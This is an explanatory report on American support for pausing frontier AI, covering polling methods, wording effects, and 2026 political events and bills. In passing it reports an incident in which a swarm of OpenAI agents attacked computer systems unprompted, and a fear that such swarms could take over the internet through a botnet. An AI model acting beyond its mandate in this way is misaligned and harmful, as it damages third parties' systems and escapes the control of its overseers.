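# Support for pausing AI development: how fast it changes and whether a change in one country tells us about others

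## What a pause would mean and how support for it is measured

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to building AI systems above some level of capability, usually until their developers meet a safety condition. It would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Only a few companies do that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They make a new model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months fitting the model to enormous quantities of data. A pause would mainly affect these runs, and chatbots already on sale would keep working. Pollsters have asked the American public about versions of the idea since 2023, and in 2026 it became a subject of mainstream American politics.

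### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

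Whether an AI system is "more powerful than GPT-4" cannot be measured directly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), written by the Future of Life Institute staff who drafted the letter, suggests using the total amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. A pause could then cover every run above some threshold and leave most AI research unaffected. The FAQ also argues that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, and acknowledges that the intended safety and governance work would take longer.

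The labs did not stop. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the letter made headlines but had no impact on the pace of the industry. Developers passed the letter's threshold, GPT-4, long ago, so a pollster who repeated the 2023 demand word for word today would be describing a much broader pause, covering many cheap and ordinary models as well as the strongest.

### Four demands that headlines run together

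Unlike a pause, a slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately reduced pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports a slowdown but says it does not mean halting model training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra months. Two months later, he still called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A survey that offered "pause or slow down" as a single answer would group Amodei with supporters of a pause, which he opposes.

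A superintelligence ban is a lasting prohibition on building AI that exceeds human ability in all areas. The main text calling for one is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want the prohibition to stay, with no set end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The ban could last longer than the 2023 pause but would restrict less at first. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interprets it as leaving AI development mostly unaffected over the next few years.

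Another demand is for ordinary regulation, meaning rules that developers must follow while they continue their work. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes an example from June 2026, Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This demand overlaps somewhat with the others. If a regulator can hold back a model that fails testing, the model's developer faces something very like a pause. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes speed limits alongside audits and risk assessments, so the slowdown would itself be part of regulation.

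Headline writers often blur these distinctions. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate change of pace would need (thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that they wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, but CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a demand to slow down now. The superintelligence statement was also misdescribed. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) said that its signatories wanted a "pause".

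Polls suggest that the public does not keep the four apart. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found nearly three-quarters of American adults in favour of slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so many people must have endorsed both continuing slowly and stopping at once. They were probably approving of whatever form of caution they were offered. People can sound more selective when pollsters offer the alternatives side by side. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its September poll as showing that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

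### Whose support, and how much they care

Public support is the share of a population that tells a survey it favours a measure. Political support is backing from people who can enact the measure, block it or campaign on it, such as legislators, parties, governments and company leaders. The two can differ widely. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of US adults, including 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a story on the same poll, notes that President Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Adults who thought AI was developing too quickly also had no obvious party to turn to. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of all adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans,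 and 39% said neither could be trusted.

Someone can say AI development is moving "too fast" and still reject every available remedy, so strictly speaking, the 64% figure does not measure public support for any of them.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and it is separate from which side they take. A voter may tell a pollster that they favour a pause but never let it affect their vote. Salience also differs from how much people have heard about AI and how strongly they feel about it. In the September poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but the question compared goals within AI policy, so the result doesn't show how AI ranks against prices or health care. To measure salience, a pollster has to make people weigh AI against other issues, for instance by asking them to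 pick the most important problems facing the country from a long list.

### How pollsters measure opinion

Pollsters interview about a thousand people to estimate what millions think. This is best justified with a probability sample, in which respondents are chosen at random and everyone in the population has a known, non-zero probability of selection. AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, uses this method. It randomly selects households from a list that covers about 97% of those in the United States, then recruits them to a standing panel by mail, email, telephone and home visits. For each poll, it draws a new sample from the panel. Even so, the response rate across all stages was only 7.4% for a July 2026 poll. The pollsters then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population on characteristics such as age, education and past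 vote.

An opt-in panel is cheaper than a probability-based one. Its members come through online ads or websites that offer rewards for taking surveys, or they enrol on their own. In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center (2023) checked three samples of each kind against high-quality government data on 28 variables, such as voting and health. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice as large. Occasionally the error is much larger. Good Authority, a site about political science, recounts how a YouGov poll drawn from an opt-in panel seemed to show that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust. When Pew surveyed a probability sample, it found that very few young Americans denied it.

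The margin of error puts a number on the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{D \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *D*, the design effect, allows for the precision that weighting costs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey. With *p* at one half, the formula returns 3.5 percentage points, which matches the published margin. Smaller groups get wider margins: in AP-NORC's July poll the figure was 3.7 points for all adults and 8.2 for independents. A comparison between two polls carries the luck of both, so if each has a margin of 3.5 points, the gap between them has a margin of nearly 5. A good deal of what newspapers describe as movement is smaller than that.

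The formula for the margin of error assumes a random sample, but pollsters also report the margin for samples that aren't random. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, an American advocacy group that polls often on AI, gives a margin of 4.2% for 1,007 likely voters reached over web panels. When panel members chose to join, such a figure doesn't account for the main worry, that they may differ from everybody else. No margin of error, even for a random sample, covers the effect of a badly worded question.

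A single poll can't show whether opinion has changed. To measure change, pollsters ask a new sample the same question in the same words. Quinnipiac University (2026) did this when it asked whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. In April 2025, 69% of adults said it was not, and in March 2026, 74% did. With samples of ordinary size, a five-point difference is close to the largest that chance alone would be likely to produce. Repeating a question also partly corrects for bias in opt-in panels. If a panel leans the same way by the same amount each time, the lean cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other, though nobody can be sure that it has stayed the same.

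A panel survey interviews the same people more than once. A poll that draws new people from a standing panel each month is not a panel survey. Of the people in Annenberg's summer survey, 1,241 had also answered in February or March. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two rounds. Treating the rounds as separate samples gives a range of 6.9 to 16.6 points for the rise. Following each person's own answers narrows the range to between 9.0 and 16.1, because the analysts no longer have to allow for having drawn different people. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by about three points, but on either method there may have been no real change.

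Surveying the same people repeatedly also reveals changes of opinion that cancel out in the totals. If a tenth of a country's people stopped supporting a pause and another tenth started, a series of ordinary polls would show no change in support.

### Why two different questions cannot make a trend

Differences in question wording can make support for a pause appear to change when nobody has changed their mind. In a hypothetical country of 100 voters, 40 want a pause on advanced AI whatever other countries do, 25 want one only if rival countries stop too, and 35 are against it. These views stay the same all year. In March a pollster asks, "Should the world's AI companies pause until their systems are safe?" and 65 say yes. In September another asks, "Should our country pause AI even if its rivals carry on?" and 40 say yes. Someone comparing only the two results would wrongly conclude that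 support had fallen by 25 points in six months, or risen by 25 points if the questions had been asked in the opposite order.

The wording of a question can change how people answer it, which is called a wording effect. Poll questions on AI leave much scope for this. YouGov (2023) began its question about the open letter by telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that in May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted them to build it quickly even if that meant mistakes. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions gave respondents only two choices, whereas AP-NORC offered "about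 right" as a middle answer, and 27% chose it.

Even polls that ask similar questions about the pace of AI are not interchangeable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. However, 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", and YouGov recruits its respondents differently from the other two pollsters. Differences like these could account for all of the rise and fall between February and September.

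### The two disputes

Readers of these polls disagree about whether support for restricting AI changes quickly. Some think a frightening incident, or a few prominent people changing sides, can change the minds of the public and politicians within months. Others think most people have favoured caution since pollsters first asked, but without strong conviction, and that much of the apparent movement comes from how questions are worded and how much attention the issue is getting.

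They also disagree about whether a change in one country tells us anything about others. This matters in practice because a pause that only one country wants is much harder to defend at home. Trump, for example, objects to slowing down on the grounds that China would benefit. Suppose American support for a pause rose by 15 points in a year. If the cause was an AI accident that made news worldwide, support might also have risen in Germany or China. If the cause was a series of local fights over data centres, there would be no particular reason to expect a rise elsewhere. The American poll result would be the same in both cases, so we could not tell from it alone whether opinion had changed in other countries.

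## The view that support can turn within months

People who expect support for a pause to grow quickly often talk about the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose at a given time without seeming extreme. On this view, politicians ignore a pause, however well it polls, until it enters the window, and then they can propose one at little risk to themselves. The people who apply this idea to AI are mostly activists and members of online forums about AI risk, and since July 2026 they have been able to cite a series of American events.

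### Why fast change is easy to miss

Holly Elmore argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that people underestimate how far opinion has moved because they forget what they used to think. Elmore organises PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, but her main example is gay marriage. In 2000, almost nobody older than her in her circle supported it. She writes that the same people don't remember that seeing two men hold hands once made them uncomfortable.

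Elmore's explanation is that people mostly judge what is acceptable by comparing themselves with those around them. They remember their relative position, such as "I'm kinder than average". When the average moves, they apply the same self-image to the new standard and conclude that they would have held the new opinion all along. Elmore writes that pausing AI "will very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable", so campaigners who ask around before the change will hear that it can't happen, even if people later say it was bound to.

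If she is right about memory, asking people whether they have changed their minds is of little use, and pollsters need a record of their earlier answers. But people can forget a slow change as completely as a quick one, and Elmore says that attitudes to civil rights shift over "years and decades". The campaign for gay marriage won, but plenty of others that looked hopeless in their early years failed, so we can't infer much about whether a pause is coming from the fact that it once looked hopeless.

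Her evidence that support can change quickly comes from the AI debate itself. When she started organising in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that voters didn't care enough about AI, that talk of extinction was too "weird" for politicians, and that nobody could stop technical progress. By June 2026, when she was writing, she thought these objections were out of date. Americans, she wrote, now ranked AI danger above abortion and guns. Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, had called extinction risk from AI the "highest and most urgent national priority". The White House had just used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which she counted as a partial pause. And David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, had posted "Yes" above an article arguing that AI development should stop at once if the companies' own warnings were true.

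Some of these shifts are smaller than they look. Romney had already written an AI safety bill in 2024, as Elmore mentions, so he had not changed sides. The White House restrictions lasted only a couple of weeks, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), and officials imposed them because they feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Cutting off access to finished models is also different from stopping a training run. Sacks agreed only to a conditional statement. When Amodei asked for a slowdown three months later, Sacks accused him of wanting rules that would hobble newer rivals, so the "Yes" was probably meant to question the companies' sincerity. The claim about abortion and guns is more interesting because it would be a real change in salience, and pollsters can check it directly.

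### Preparing for 40% agreement

*Our current big stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose full title adds "not preparing for 40% agreement", begins by arguing that until 2023, people who worried about AI tried to stop others from building dangerous systems by doing more research on AI. They thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban. When the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation, they had little ready to offer.

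The author expects them to repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Some time before AI transforms the world, 40% of people will probably realise that it could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing their jobs every month. The United States might then treat the manufacture of AI chips as it treats uranium enrichment. That would take detailed knowledge of chip supply chains and their choke points, which the author wants people to start acquiring now. The argument assumes only that opinion can move faster than anyone can design a policy, not that anyone can predict when it will.

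The author did not calculate the 40% and describes the post as a take "from the gut". Much depends on what counts as agreement. Most American adults already favoured an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, and nothing like uranium controls followed. But the author has in mind people who share the author's level of fear about losing control of AI, a far more demanding standard than telling a pollster they favour a pause.

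One reader objected that public opinion hardly matters, citing *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a well-known study of which groups' preferences predict American policy. Its statistical model gave average citizens a weight of 0.03, against 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups. On those figures, a few executives changing their minds would affect policy more than a large swing in the polls. However, Spencer Greenberg, quoted elsewhere in the discussion, pointed out that the model explained only 7% of the variation in which policies passed, so it is weak evidence that any of these groups decides policy. Another reader worried that AI would become partisan once it was a mainstream issue, as COVID precautions did. Opinion could then still move quickly, but in opposite directions in the two parties.

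### A window that opened in July

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems without being asked to. People now call this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company whose website developers use to share AI models. On 25 July, Leong wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* (2026) that the hack "has blown the Overton Window right open". He asked effective altruists, whose movement puts much of its effort into AI risk, how to use the opportunity. He didn't expect it to last, because the one after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 hadn't.

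Leong offered this as an impression, and the replies contain anecdotes on both sides. One reader said the incident was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another said people on Reddit hated data centres enough to back almost any rule against them, but dismissed the incident as marketing for AI. If the second reader was right, the people angriest about AI were among those least moved by the incident.

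The evidence that the earlier opening closed is stronger. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Amodei wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that attention had since swung towards AI's opportunities. He called the swing unfortunate because "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". By his account, the mood among people who follow AI changed quickly, then changed back while the danger grew. An argument that cites the first change as proof that politics can move fast is incomplete if it leaves out the reversal.

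### From the employees' letter to the September call

Within days of the July incident, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. Lieu cited the incident as a reason for the bill. The bill is ordinary regulation. Its maximum fine is about $20 million a day, which thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, considers highly affordable for a company that would otherwise have to stop serving its model.

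Another pair, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act at about the same time. It would require safety plans and incident reports like those some states already require, and it would create an emergency power to order shutdowns. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its hacking abilities, persuaded her to support the bill they negotiated. She is one of the clearer cases of a legislator influenced by events, but that announcement came before July.

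On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter requesting tools to control the speed of AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter had support from senior leaders (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). CNN linked the letter to the OpenAI incident, but the signatories gave a different reason. They said that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that none of them could realistically slow down alone. The incident may have drawn attention to the letter without having caused it.

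Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that week. He told reporters that the employees' petition was "very important" and that companies needed to pace AI as models became more capable. But he added, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration."

On 3 September, after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called for a superintelligence ban and a pause on advanced models. Sanders was already hostile to the industry. He had earlier been the first member of Congress to demand a moratorium on building data centres (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). A day later, a letter published on the New York State Assembly's website (New York State Assembly, 2026) urged all frontier labs to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with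 outsiders able to verify it.

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described legislators as very slow and asked for mandatory testing. Axios reported that he thought more aggressive rules might become necessary later. On 12 September, he published a call for companies to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he said, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. And although the July incident did little economic damage, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

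He proposed that each company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help because competition law may prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Altman agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. He also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Six or seven weeks earlier he had refused to say "deceleration", so his is the quickest change of position in the sequence. The other endorsements were less surprising. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei, but he had already signed the 2023 letter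 calling for a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him too, and one of the July signatories had already listed Hassabis among the leaders who publicly supported being able to slow down. All of these were statements, and the only firm commitment was to outside evaluators, who can check a company's safety practices but can't slow it down.

### Trump's refusal

Trump answered on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated, that "negative forces" were behind them, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to stop pretending they needed permission. A day later Trump called the whole thing "a hoax"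 during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

All of this was consistent with Trump's earlier position. He had revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would start calling it "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Campaigners already used that word for the technology they wanted to ban, which Trump was promising to build first.

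Even so, he had said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", and when the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later in the autumn. By Amodei's account, it advocated industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems to have become more willing to discuss safeguards while still rejecting any slowdown.

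### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, place a temporary pause on other advanced systems, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. News reports mostly described a ban on systems that exceed human ability, but "match or exceed" is a lower threshold, and a strict regulator could argue that some existing models already meet it.

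Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend partly on how quickly a president filled the department's posts. Afterwards, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and obtain approval before release.

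The bill would also prohibit what its sponsors call precursors of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements with other countries to ban superintelligence everywhere.

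Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar, the bill's co-sponsor, acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

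The Democrats most often mentioned as presidential candidates for 2028 were also hurrying to act on AI, but through ordinary regulation. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom's order did not pause any AI development, though it came closer to binding law than anything else politicians did that September.

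### The elections and the November proposals

The November midterms gave Democrats control of the House and Senate from January 2027. This may matter more than any of the company leaders' statements, because it changed who can bring a bill to a vote. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that AI would be a top priority for the new majority. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, said that voters had sent a message that they were unhappy about AI. That is hard to establish from the election, because people also voted on many other issues.

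The new majority has promised legislation on AI, but this could fall well short of a pause. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects Trump's administration to veto anything the majority passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing. Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely.

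Company leaders' positions kept changing after the elections. On 23 November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits on AI development. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want frontier companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In four months Altman had gone from rejecting the word "deceleration" to proposing a limit on AI, though the limit would rise and no one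 would have to stop now.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published the same day, would let the government block a dangerous training run and might require developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait of this kind. It had also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend). That delay, which Anthropic imposed on itself and could have cancelled at any time, is the nearest thing to a pause in the American sequence of events.

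### How much the sequence proves

Between July and November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies came to support limits that most of them had not been asking for in the spring, two legislators introduced a bill to pause advanced AI, and the party more inclined to regulate won Congress. This is the best evidence that support can turn within months, but it concerns political support. Public opinion moved far less in the repeated polls on AI regulation.

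Most of the people who moved furthest were already worried about AI. Amodei had been warning about its risks for years, and Sanders was the industry's best-known critic in the Senate. Trump, Johnson and Sacks had opposed a slowdown and still did afterwards. A stronger test of Leong's claim would be whether a prominent opponent changed sides because of the July incident. Altman, who had accepted "pacing" but not slowing, is the closest example.

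Company leaders may also have motives that could change. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell its shares to the public (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The company in the lead has less to lose from a speed limit than its competitors do. Sacks suspected that the companies were afraid of being sued over a cyberattack. These suspicions don't show that the executives were insincere, and delaying a stock market listing or a training run costs money, but they make it risky to assume that the same executives would support a slowdown if they fell behind. Outside Anthropic, Amodei's November proposals met with "a chilly reception" (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

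Congress has not enacted a pause, a slowdown or a superintelligence ban. If Amodei dated the earlier mood correctly, concern about AI stayed near its peak for perhaps two years after ChatGPT and then faded without producing a federal safety law. The window that opened in July 2026 could easily last until the new Congress meets in January 2027. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, so unless the window stays open for more than two years, a compulsory pause would need his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

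## The view that support was broad from the start and is shallow

Less than two weeks after the open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The answers split 41%, 28%, 9%, 4% and 18%. If YouGov listed them in the usual order, from strong support to strong opposition with "not sure" last, 69% were in favour and 13% against.

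People who doubt that the public has changed its mind can start from this result, which dates from when ChatGPT was four months old and no swarm of AI agents had attacked anybody's computers. If two-thirds of Americans already wanted a pause in 2023, the dramatic shift of 2026 was among executives and legislators, and there is little change in public opinion to explain. These sceptics also hold that the support was never deep. Someone who takes ten seconds to say yes to a proposal they first heard of in the question may say no as soon as a neighbour points out a drawback.

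### Four polls with nearly the same result

Later polls produced similar figures. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports 67% in favour and 16% against, from a survey Verasight sponsored itself. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 64% support for an "immediate pause". The institute wrote the 2023 letter, and the firm Bryson Gillette carried out the survey. In late September 2026, the progressive firm Data for Progress found that likely voters backed the new Sanders–Casar bill by 68% to 25%, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

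| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, no outside sponsor named | 20,810 adults | "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", worldwide, introduced as the request of more than 1,000 technology leaders | 69% |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight, for itself | 1,509 adults | A "temporary pause" on building AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulation is stronger, introduced as the idea of "some experts" | 67% |
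| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | 64% |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% |

The polls have too little in common for their similar figures to show that opinion hasn't moved. YouGov asked about a six-month pause, and Verasight about a halt lasting until regulation caught up. Data for Progress put a pause and a permanent ban into one question, so anyone who wanted only one of them had to accept or reject both. It also surveyed likely voters rather than adults in general. Bryson Gillette offered both "neither support nor oppose" and "not sure", which probably lowered its support figure by giving undecided people two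 ways to avoid taking a side. These differences could have hidden a real change in support of ten points in either direction.

It is still odd that 69% accepted a six-month pause and 68% accepted a permanent ban with a pause on top. The six-month pause is a much smaller request, and people who had thought about the drawbacks should accept it more readily. Many Americans were probably answering a simpler question each time, something like "should AI companies be more careful?" It is possible, but less likely, that they became more willing to restrict AI at the same rate as the proposals became more drastic.

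Opposition varied more than support did. It was 13% in YouGov's poll, 16% in Verasight's and 25% in Data for Progress's, while the undecided share was 18%, 17% and about 7%, respectively. People may have been making up their minds. But likely voters may also be more willing to give an opinion, and some people who would accept a pause may have opposed a permanent ban.

### When people can choose regulation instead

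A yes-or-no question about a pause leaves people to imagine the alternative, and many probably imagine AI companies doing whatever they like. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI), describes a better test. In June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy, which AIPI calls an outright ban, was actually a pause, because it would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe.

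Voters preferred a pause to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to a pause by 66% to 21%. About two in three of the pause's supporters seem to have dropped it when offered rules instead. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of regulation more than they were calling for prohibition.

The margin probably exaggerates how much people prefer standards. The institute told voters that the standards would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed that had little reason to want a pause as well, but much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a pause is about whether standards can do these things. Still, the pause lost by 45 points, so a more neutral description of the standards would have to change a great many voters' answers to reverse the result.

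The institute repeated the exercise with data centres, wording the ban identically in both pairings. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban them locally. When the alternative came with guardrails, such as security standards and retraining for workers, only 38% did. None of the guardrails would make a data centre quieter or lower electricity bills, so some of the people who switched were probably reacting to whether there were rules at all.

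When the institute gave voters no alternatives to choose from, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is hard to reconcile with the 21% who chose to hold back more powerful AI until research proves it safe, though the two results don't strictly contradict each other. A system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, and some voters may have expected the mandatory standards to provide the control they wanted. But much of the gap probably comes from the format, since voters can agree with a statement without giving anything up.

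People who worry about AI don't necessarily support a pause either. The September CBS News poll found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

Support for waiting looks firmer when the question is only about superhuman AI, which the Future of Life Institute's survey defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that survey, 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it or that nobody should until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The equivalent figure was 57% for expert-level AI, which would match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. People picked one position from several, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain these results. They suggest that a ban on superintelligence, at least one that lasts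 until scientists are satisfied, could have firmer support than a pause on everything stronger than today's models.

The AI Policy Institute's results also show that voters weren't answering at random, which would have split each pair about evenly. Voters as a group preferred standards to a pause, a pause to no regulation, and standards to no regulation, the last by the widest margin, 78% to 8%. Most people seem fairly sure that somebody should restrain the AI companies but much less sure how.

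### Setting caution against China

A good test of public support would make people weigh caution against President Trump's argument about China. The Fox News poll of December 2025 came close. It offered a choice between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and respondents chose caution by four to one. According to Balara, women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely to favour caution than men, Republicans and voters over 65, but a majority of every group favoured it.

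This was a fairly gentle test of Trump's argument, because the choice did not say that the United States might lose its lead by being cautious. A voter could pick it and assume the country would keep its lead. "Careful" is also an easy word to like, and being careful doesn't require a pause. A company that spends an extra month testing a model is being careful. A harder question would ask whether American companies should stop even if Chinese companies carried on and overtook them. Support would very likely be lower, though the Fox result doesn't show how much lower.

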